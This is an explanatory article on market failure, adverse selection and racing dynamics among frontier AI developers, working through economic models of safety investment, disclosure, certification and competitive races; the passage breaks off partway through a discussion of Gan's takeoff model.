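# Adverse selection and market failure in competitive AI development

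## What are market failure and adverse selection?

A market failure occurs when firms and customers pursuing their own interests produce a result that could be improved for everyone affected. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. The owner and the buyers are content with the price, which does not fully account for the harm to people downstream. Adverse selection, in its strict sense, is a market failure in which good products or good customers drop out of a market because one side cannot observe quality or risk. Researchers now apply both ideas to the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They worry that these companies compete for private rewards while much of the harm their systems could do would fall on people who are neither their owners nor their customers.

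### Who competes, and for what

The main American competitors in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The main Chinese competitors include ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Business customers are a large part of what AI developers compete for. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracked spending by American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In October, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, whose share had risen by 2.2 percentage points in a month. The average price of a million tokens (the word fragments developers count to measure use) fell 21% over the same month. In these data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue, so losing a few big accounts would cost a developer a lot of revenue. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are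 Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic's hard line on discounts gave OpenAI an opening.

AI companies are raising very large sums, which go largely into computing power. In June, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (Fiegerman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised that amount at a valuation of $965 billion before filing for a stock market listing. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out, according to *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the prospectus Anthropic published in October, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

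Companies also bid for a small pool of researchers. In June, Google DeepMind lost two of its best-known scientists within three days, John Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI, according to the Chinese trade report *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026). The report cites pay packages of up to $300 million over four years but warns that some circulating figures are inflated. Rivals are partly buying know-how, which 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes as a "recipe" that includes how large to make a model, how to mix the data, and which experiments have already failed. One headhunter in that article estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale training.

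Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list the usual advantages of being first: an early leader can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. They also concede that late entrants often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction to it. The value of being first in AI is therefore an assumption, though investors and companies act on it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) predicted that the first company to list its shares would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and it expects to lose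 to rivals if it does not manage this.

### Four ways the market can fail

Companies can compete and still make safe products. If buyers know how dangerous a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one, and the company that sells it loses money and reputation. Askell and colleagues take this argument from the economics of product safety, which holds that companies spend the right amount on safety in a well-functioning market where everybody has accurate information. Four market failures can prevent this.

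An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims bear the psychological and social costs, and neither the developer's accounts nor the product's price reflects them.

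Suppose a developer can run extra security tests for $10 million. The tests would prevent $50 million of expected damage, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability (for example, a 1% chance of a $5 billion accident). The developer would bear $4 million of that damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the other $46 million. Society would gain a net $40 million (50 − 10) from the tests, but the developer would lose $6 million (10 − 4), so it declines to run them even if it knows all these figures exactly.

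If the people at risk paid the developer $8 million to run the tests, the developer would end up $2 million ahead and they would end up $38 million ahead. Such a deal is hard to make when millions of people are at risk, they do not know in advance who will be harmed, and they cannot check whether the developer ran the tests. In general, a developer that bears a share *s* of the damage *D* will pay for a measure costing *c* only if *sD* > *c*, while society benefits whenever *D* > *c*. In this example, the developer's share is 8%, and it would have to exceed 20% for the developer to pay for the tests itself. The example includes no rival, so a monopolist would also skip the tests.

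Some benefits also reach people who did not pay for them. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that its provider cannot stop others from using. Published safety research is an example. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but a developer that funded the method alone would lose $6 million, so each would prefer that another pay. A company can keep a commercial method secret, at least until its staff leave, but keeping a safety method secret defeats much of its purpose, because an accident at a rival's laboratory can hurt the same public.

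Hidden quality is a failure of information. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this remains undisclosed. A hospital buying an AI system is therefore in roughly the position of an airline passenger who cannot inspect the aircraft's software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible. Developers do not know everything either, because tests before release often fail to predict how a system behaves in use. Disclosure can only share what developers already know, so somebody has to research the rest first.

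Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. The term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may park less carefully. An AI developer can have similar cover because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues point out that this cap gives companies a reason to underweight the worst accidents. If a company worth $965 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, at least four fifths of the loss would land on others. Insurance may not close the gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Those who stand to bear the loss could demand more care, or charge for its absence, if they could see how carefully a developer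 tests, but mostly they cannot. Companies still have some private reason for care despite the cap, since a disaster wide enough to hit a company and its own customers would harm the company too.

### What competition adds

The speed-safety trade-off is the assumption that time, staff or computing power spent on safety is lost to faster development, and vice versa. The assumption can hold even if safety work helps build better products, as long as the same resources would speed up development more if spent elsewhere.

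Bengio and colleagues treat this trade-off as central to market failure. Companies have weak reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. It is also unclear how far existing liability law covers such harms, because responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that builds an application and the user. Governments may face a similar trade-off if they believe that other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Bengio and colleagues say only that companies "may" face these trade-offs, and they do not estimate how much safety work goes undone as a result. Several developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but evidence on whether these work in the long run is limited.

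### Two meanings of adverse selection

Writers on AI use "adverse selection" for two different processes, and it pays to keep them apart.

Adverse selection, in the strict sense, is a market failure caused by hidden quality. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, is the classic treatment. Suppose AI customers want a well-tested system but cannot tell it from a poorly tested one. They will pay the same for both. Testing costs money, so the careful developer earns less on each sale and either stops testing or leaves the market. Customers then lose the well-tested system they would have paid for.

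In the looser sense, adverse selection means that competition gives the most influence to the developers that worry least about risk. This can happen even when everybody knows which companies cut corners. It requires developers that differ in caution, a trade-off between speed and safety, and some reward for speed, such as customers, capital or staff, that a company can use to extend its lead. No company has to change its behaviour, since the cautious ones can lose influence each year while remaining just as cautious.

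The two problems need different remedies. Independent tests, audits, or a warranty that only the maker of a safe product could afford to offer can fix the strict problem by giving buyers trustworthy information. The same information may do little about the looser problem, because a perfectly informed customer may still buy a system that is fast, cheap and dangerous mainly to outsiders. Reducing the advantage of being incautious requires either making developers pay for the harm or imposing a rule that limits every competitor at once. But a common limit on the pace of development would not help a hospital tell a good system from a bad one.

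### Nash equilibrium and the race to the bottom

Competition can leave companies with a result that none of them likes, as an invented game shows. Companies A and B compete for $100 million in profit, and each decides whether to run the $10 million tests from the earlier example. If they make the same choice, they split the profit evenly. If only one skips the tests, it reaches customers sooner and gets $70 million, and the other gets $30 million. As before, each company that skips the tests causes $50 million of expected damage. Of that, $4 million falls on the company itself, $9 million on its rival and $37 million on the public. The rival is harmed because an accident at one AI company damages trust in all of them.

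| Millions of dollars | B tests | B skips tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests** | A 40, B 40, public 0 | A 11, B 66, public −37 |
| **A skips tests** | A 66, B 11, public −37 | A 37, B 37, public −74 |

For example, if A tests and B skips, A gets 30 − 10 − 9 = 11 and B gets 70 − 4 = 66.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both companies to skip testing, because a company that went back to testing alone would fall from 37 to 11. If both tested, either could go from 40 to 66 by skipping. Yet both companies would be better off if both tested, since each would get 40 instead of 37, and the public would be spared $74 million of expected damage.

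A race to the bottom is a sequence in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others have lowered theirs or are expected to. In the basic step described by Askell and colleagues, one company cuts its spending on safety and improves its expected place in the race. This worsens the expected places of the others, so they cut their spending to catch up. Expecting the first cut is enough to make them do this. In the table, each company would skip the tests whatever its rival did. In other circumstances, its choice would depend on what it expected its rival to do. For example, if getting ahead brought little benefit, falling behind meant ruin, and accidents did enough harm to the company that caused them, each company would test only as long as it trusted the other to test.

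Rivalry also raises the penalty needed to make testing worthwhile. The developer with no competitor in the earlier example needed a penalty of just over $6 million. In the table, the gain from skipping is $26 million, so the penalty has to be more than four times as large. Making each company pay for all the damage it causes would still be enough here, since that adds $46 million to the cost of skipping. It would not be enough if the company that skipped took the entire market, because its gain would then be $56 million, which is one reason the size of the reward for being first matters so much.

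Contests with this structure can benefit the public. In a price war, companies end up worse off than if they had all held back, but customers benefit. The fall in token prices is an example. The table describes a social problem because it includes losses to people outside the market. In older industries, law and custom have shifted much of that kind of loss back onto producers. Askell and colleagues consider this the most plausible reason that drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety.

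The table also assumes that companies care only about profit, which those three authors call a worst case and do not believe. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must by law weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends what Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, calls a "race to the top", the opposite of a race to the bottom. But good intentions have to be stronger under competition. The developer without a rival would run the tests if it counted each dollar of harm to others as about 13 cents of its own money, while a company in the table would have to count it as about 70 cents. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will adopt pacing, which means holding capability development to the speed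 at which safety work can keep up, only if the rest of the industry does too.

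## Can customers recognise safety, and will they pay for it?

Customers could put some pressure on developers to be careful where good intentions are not enough. If customers recognised a safer system and paid more for it, a careful developer could keep its standards without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Economists have mostly studied the first condition, whether buyers can recognise quality.

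### How unsafe systems drive out safe ones

Suppose a safe AI system costs 8 to supply and is worth 10 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 3 and is worth 4. Half of the systems on offer are safe. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, with a gain of 2 on each safe system and 1 on each unsafe one. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is 7. Safe suppliers would lose 1 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 4. Unsafe suppliers still make 1 per sale, but the gain of 2 on each safe system is lost.

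The result depends on the share *s* of systems that are safe. Buyers will pay up to 4 + 6*s*, which covers the safe supplier's cost only when *s* is at least two thirds. If four in five systems are safe, the price is 8.8 and safe suppliers stay in business, but they earn 0.8 on each sale while unsafe suppliers earn 5.8. Unlike the owner of a used car, who cannot choose its quality, an AI developer largely chooses how safe a system to build, so a market that starts with mostly safe systems may not keep them.

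Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that a market can vanish. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on sale is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price, so no car sells, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof's explanation was that when buyers judge by the average, a seller who offers something better raises the average for all sellers and keeps very little of the benefit.

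### What buyers can check

Before they buy, customers can compare prices, speed, contract terms and published test scores. They can also run a trial to see how the system handles their own work and some obviously dangerous requests. After a few months of use, they know about the frequent failures, such as wrong totals or code that does not run, but much else about the system's quality stays hidden. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it, as with many medical treatments and car repairs. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, argue that much of AI's quality is hard to judge in this way. A fluent answer may contain invented citations, a program may fail only in unusual cases, and bad legal advice may persuade anyone who is not a lawyer.

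Rare failures are hard to detect, even for a customer who checks everything. Suppose one system leaks confidential data once in 10,000 tasks and another once in a million. A firm that gives the worse system 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no leak, so it probably couldn't tell the two systems apart. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks without a leak, and it would have to notice any leak.

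Customers cannot judge some aspects of safety from their own use of a system. A law firm that uses an AI system to draft contracts does not learn whether the developer cut its tests short, whether thieves could copy the model from the developer's servers, or how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Large customers can ask about these things, but they mostly have to trust the answers.

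Akerlof expected markets to develop defences of their own. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. In the example of the two AI systems, failures make the unsafe one worth 6 less. A supplier that promises to compensate customers for those failures can charge 10 for either system, but the promise costs the unsafe supplier 6 per sale. The unsafe supplier then earns 1 (10 − 3 − 6) and the safe supplier earns 2, so the safe system is again the more profitable one. According to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), some AI suppliers have tried to keep up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses.

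Both defences work only for failures that customers notice and can trace to the supplier. A developer can therefore gain a reputation for safety by having no visible accidents, and a careless developer may also go years without one.

### Why good sellers should disclose, and why many do not

The supplier of a safe system has an obvious reason to prove that it is safe, but the unravelling argument predicts that almost every supplier will disclose. Suppose five systems are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to buyers, who cannot tell them apart and so pay the average, 6, for any of them. If each supplier can prove its system's value at no cost, the suppliers of the two best systems will do so, because their systems are worth more than 6. Buyers then know that the remaining systems are worth 6, 4 and 2 and will pay only 4, so the supplier of the middle system also gains by disclosing. The average falls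 to 3, the next supplier discloses, and buyers can infer that the last system is the worst. Autor (2004), in the MIT lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, calls this the full disclosure principle and describes it as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem, since the good products drive down the price of the bad ones.

Cost is the simplest reason for unravelling to stop early. In one of Autor's examples, paintings are worth 50% more to buyers than to their owners, and an appraisal costs $5,000. An owner can recover the fee only if the painting is worth at least $10,000 to them. Owners of cheaper paintings will not get them appraised, and buyers who cannot judge these paintings will not buy them. By the same logic, the safe AI supplier will pay up to 2 per sale for convincing proof, but will still leave the market if proof costs more.

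Unravelling also requires buyers to treat silence as bad news. An AI developer may be silent because it found a problem, because it never looked for one, or because it has a commercial reason to keep quiet. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models one such commercial reason. In the paper, a laboratory has proof that its new AI system is dangerous, for instance because the system can break into widely used software. A public warning lets others repair the software, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, which may lead the rival to speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when that happens, so in Ding's model they withhold warnings more often. The paper's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in common software. OpenAI's chief executive called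 the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Disclosure is also worth little if the seller controls the test and nobody can see how it works. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, imagine a dealer with 100 cars, 30 of them good, who promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. A car with a pass then has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for a customer to buy it. But customers see only that 60 cars passed, so the dealer can keep the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead without changing the published figures. Customers anticipate this and ignore the grades, so no cars sell.

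A developer that designs, runs and reports its own safety tests is in a similar position if safe systems cost it more to supply. That condition matters, as another example from Lin and Liu shows. In it, a school grades its own students and gains more from placing the able ones in jobs, so it has no reason to swap the grades and employers can believe them.

Even a truthful independent certificate achieves little if few customers understand it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, one firm can offer a more reliable but slower system. Suppose the extra reliability is worth 10 to a user and the delay reduces that value by 2, so the real advantage is 8. Every user notices the delay, but only those who understand the certificate count the reliability. If half of them understand it, the average perceived advantage is 3 (0.5 × 10 − 2). If only one in ten does, it is −1, and the better system looks worse.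 For some levels of cost, both firms then sell the less reliable system, although society would be better off if one of them switched. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

A good certifier can fix several of these problems. It picks the test, which stops a supplier from swapping good and bad systems behind an unchanged pass rate, and it can turn a long technical report into a grade that a busy buyer understands. With confidential access to a model, it could also check claims without publishing the developer's methods. But the certifier needs a reason to be honest. Lin and Liu point out that credit rating agencies may publish higher ratings in return for future business.

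Experience in other markets suggests that certification and compulsory disclosure can work. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of this evidence. Displaying hygiene grades in restaurants improved hygiene and moved customers towards the cleaner ones. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food tended to use them and others often did not, while compulsory labels also showed which foods were less healthy. Published scores for hospitals and doctors affected patients' choices but also led some providers to select their patients by risk. An AI developer could similarly learn to do well on the certifier's test without becoming much safer. Restaurant hygiene is also far easier to inspect than an AI model, so these results probably overstate what a certificate could do for AI.

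### An experiment with hidden AI quality

At the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Erlei and colleagues presented an experiment on how people choose among AI systems without knowing which are good. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants had to work out the number from experience.

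Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A benchmark group of 30 people, which faced nine lemons, saw the quality of each system's training data as well and could therefore identify the good system with certainty. Each of the six other groups had 50 people.

The table gives the chance that a delegated decision would be right, calculated from these settings on the assumption that participants with a label always picked a system whose label was high.

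| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy label | Full information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **3** | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| **6** | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| **9** | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. At that accuracy, delegating with six lemons was worthwhile only if people had the label. With nine lemons, people were better off deciding for themselves even with the label, because three lemons carried the same label as the one good system.

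Participants who saw only names delegated somewhat less when lemons were common, but they adjusted far too little. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected these errors.

The accuracy label did not change how often people delegated, but it improved their choice of system. Over ten decisions, it raised earnings by 36 coins with three lemons and by 24 with six. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, so each gain equalled roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons, the gain of 8 coins was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

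Full information raised earnings by 91 coins over ten decisions, compared with names only. Yet participants with full information delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, although they could have delegated them all to a system that was right 90% of the time. They gave up around a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not measure which of these was responsible. The exact percentage is uncertain because the group had only 30 people, but the result is evidence against the idea that customers will make full use of good information.

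The experiment is weaker evidence about safety. Its lemons differed from the good systems in accuracy, and they did worse than a coin toss, a much wider gap than buyers usually face between leading products. A mistake affected only the person who made it. There were no real sellers, so nobody could leave the market, cut quality or publish a misleading label, and Akerlof's spiral could not begin. Participants also could not pay extra for a safer system, so the experiment did not test whether they would.

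### The case that markets reward safety

Tomei and colleagues are more optimistic about markets. They argue that uncertainty about risk is a major reason why large firms hesitate to adopt AI, so a supplier that reduces the uncertainty can win business. In their formula, a system's value to a buyer is its expected return minus a penalty for how widely the results might vary. Suppose a buyer subtracts half a point for each point of spread. A system with an expected return of 10 and a spread of 4 is worth 8, while one with an expected return of 9 and a spread of 1 is worth 8.5, so the buyer chooses the more predictable system despite its lower expected return.

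Buyers can act on such preferences by writing safety requirements into contracts or asking for an audit, and investors can ask similar questions before investing. Large customers have the staff to do this, and they provide most of developers' revenue, as Kharazian's data showed. Tomei and colleagues nevertheless accept that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society. The expected return in their formula is the buyer's own, so it leaves out harm to others unless somebody adds it.

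Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses how this kind of pressure would pass along a supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, directly bears the penalty or loss of reputation.

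The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and finally competes with the other agencies for customers. Tsoy solves the model backwards, because each decision depends on what the parties expect to happen next.

In the final stage, an agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs. It can sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. Accident costs per unit sold are *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of safety data behind the agency's chatbot, *b* is the accident cost per unit when *N* = 1, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. One stage earlier, each agency adds data until the last item saves only as much as it costs. This gives a target of

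*N* = (β*bA*/*c*)^(1/(1+β)),

where *c* is the price of an item of data and *A* measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its own costs. The provider's training counts towards the target. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total does not fall.

Part of *A* is the value of business taken from rivals, which benefits one agency but not the agencies as a group. Competition therefore leads agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, the opposite of a race to the bottom. With five agencies, moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 1, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target about 53% above the profit-maximising level for the industry.

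Adding competitors can still reduce safety investment. Under the same assumptions, an agency's target is about 17% lower with five agencies than with two, because each has a smaller business to protect. The 53% is also measured against a low baseline that counts only profits. If benefits to the agencies' customers are included, the five agencies invest about 3% too little.

At the first stage, the provider gains from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. If it captures half of the agencies' gains, it has half the incentive to create them. If fees are flat subscriptions and the provider's data loses some of its value when agencies apply it to their own tasks (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise joint profits. The agencies would be better off if they all paid for more, but each negotiates separately. They make up the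 shortfall at a higher cost as long as they add enough training of their own, but if they add none, final safety can fall short too.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, that become rarer with more training data. It assumes that this extra data never makes the system less useful, which removes much of the trade-off between speed and safety. Because it includes only one provider, it does not cover rivalry between frontier developers. It does give a plausible reason to expect ordinary commercial pressure to reduce everyday errors, provided that someone notices them and the firms pay for them.

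### When a weak rule lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain and finds that a badly placed rule can make matters worse. In its simplest game, a provider builds a model to some level of safety and a specialist firm then improves it for a particular use. Customers pay for safety, so revenue rises with the final level. The table uses a version in which revenue equals the final safety level, the two firms split it evenly, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

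| Rule | Provider's safety level | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Specialist must reach 0.40** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that requires the specialist to reach 0.40 reduces safety when the market already delivers 0.50. The rule guarantees 0.40 even if the provider does nothing, so the provider stops investing and still collects half the revenue. The specialist accepts this because a profit of 0.04 is better than leaving the market. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist alone reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple type in which both firms share the revenue, some weak rule will reduce safety.

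In this example, stronger rules on both firms double safety and raise both firms' profits. The firms could not achieve this with a promise, because if the provider built to 0.50 after the specialist promised to reach 1.00, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The law makes the promise believable, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum for the downstream firms changes nothing and a stricter one raises safety, although a very strict one could make firms give up on AI. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Whether the firms bargain before or after investing probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' game, they agree on how to split revenue before either invests, so the provider can cut its effort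 and keep its share. In Tsoy's, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that has skimped gets less. A large customer that can renegotiate its contract is closer to Tsoy's case, while a small firm that pays the list price has less power to punish a careless provider.

### Safety that protects other people

In both of these models, unsafe systems cost somebody in the market money. Better information changes what customers buy much less when the harm falls on outsiders. The developer in the earlier example could spend $10 million on tests that would prevent $50 million of expected damage, including $4 million to itself. Suppose its customers would bear another $5 million, know the exact amount and can verify that the tests took place. They would pay up to $5 million more for the tested system. The developer would then gain at most $9 million from tests that cost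 $10 million, so it would still not run them, even though they would also prevent $41 million of expected damage to strangers.

Customers have even less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that could hit everyone. Such a disaster would harm a hospital whichever AI system it had bought. Suppose the hospital's expected loss is $1 million, the dangerous developer has 10,000 customers of equal size, and the risk is proportional to its sales. If the hospital alone switches to a safer supplier, its expected loss falls by about $100. It would rationally refuse to pay $1,000 more to switch, even though all 10,000 customers would gain if they switched together at that price.

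Most customers will probably pay mainly for safety that protects themselves. They will leave a developer whose system leaks their files much sooner than one whose system helps criminals attack somebody else. Some customers will also pay to protect others, out of conscience or fear of being associated with a scandal. A government that buys for a whole country has more reason to do so, since many of the people at risk are its own citizens.

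## Why would a company race towards a result it fears?

Customers may not pay a company to protect strangers, but the company should still want to avoid disasters that would destroy it too. The leaders of the main developers say they take such dangers seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. These executives may not mean what they say, but game theory offers another explanation, in which they sincerely fear a disaster and race anyway.

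### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society*, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race ends when somebody builds the system.

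The size of the risk is therefore a choice. Amodei (2026) takes the same view of the real world in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the risks depend heavily on what developers do, and he rejects the idea that they are a fixed roll of the dice.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. The team does not care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

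A company can have high enmity without hating its rivals, for example because it would lose all its customers to the winner or because it expects the winner to abuse its power. Amodei's worry that holding back could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments would also count as enmity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Taken literally, the phrase implies an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

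Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, since the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

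The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it can choose full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.05. It would then have slightly less than a 5% chance of a win worth 1, which is no better than the 25% chance it already has of a rival's win worth 0.2 to it. Halving the enmity to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5 and reduces the chance of disaster to 50%.

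The leader could still choose full precautions. The follower would then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 20%. But the leader values a safe win by the follower at only 0.2, so an 80% chance of one is worth 0.16 to it. Because racing is worth 0.25, the leader knowingly picks the far more dangerous outcome, even though it regards a disaster as the worst possible result.

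If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win. The leader's payoff would be 1 and the follower's 0.2, each four times what that team gets by racing. But this is not a Nash equilibrium, because the follower could lower its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.2.

The formula gives the safest equilibrium. A follower that took no precautions could keep the leader's safety level down to 0.2, but if the follower won, disaster would be certain.

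Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk. If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and their enmity is 0.8, their formula gives an average disaster risk of 59%. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, leads are larger, skill matters more relative to skipping precautions, and the average risk falls to 35%. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the range. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to make skill matter more, beyond directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They are more hopeful about enmity, which rivals could reduce by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects.

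### How much is externality and how much is contest?

The contest causes all the danger in this model. Teams with no enmity take full precautions, because they lose nothing if another team overtakes them and have no other reason to hurry. Real developers do have other reasons, such as earlier revenue, and they bear only part of the risk they create. They might therefore go too fast even without a prize for being first.

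In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the two causes. The paper models a takeoff period, from AI that can do all of a developer's coding to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Three developers divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, which always gets 5%. Each developer chooses a share for capability research and keeps it for the whole period.

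A larger share makes the takeoff shorter, which leaves less time to learn how to control each new level of capability. Going slowly is also dangerous, because developers spend longer with systems they do not fully control. Over the range that matters in Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so slowing down reduces total risk.

A catastrophe wipes out all three companies. If there is none, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as one of these businesses. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level.

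Suppose a developer could save a month by doing more capability research. At a discount rate of 3% a year, getting its money a month sooner is worth 0.25% of its expected payoff. The month also raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 35%, which is worth another 2.5%. The total private gain is 2.75%.

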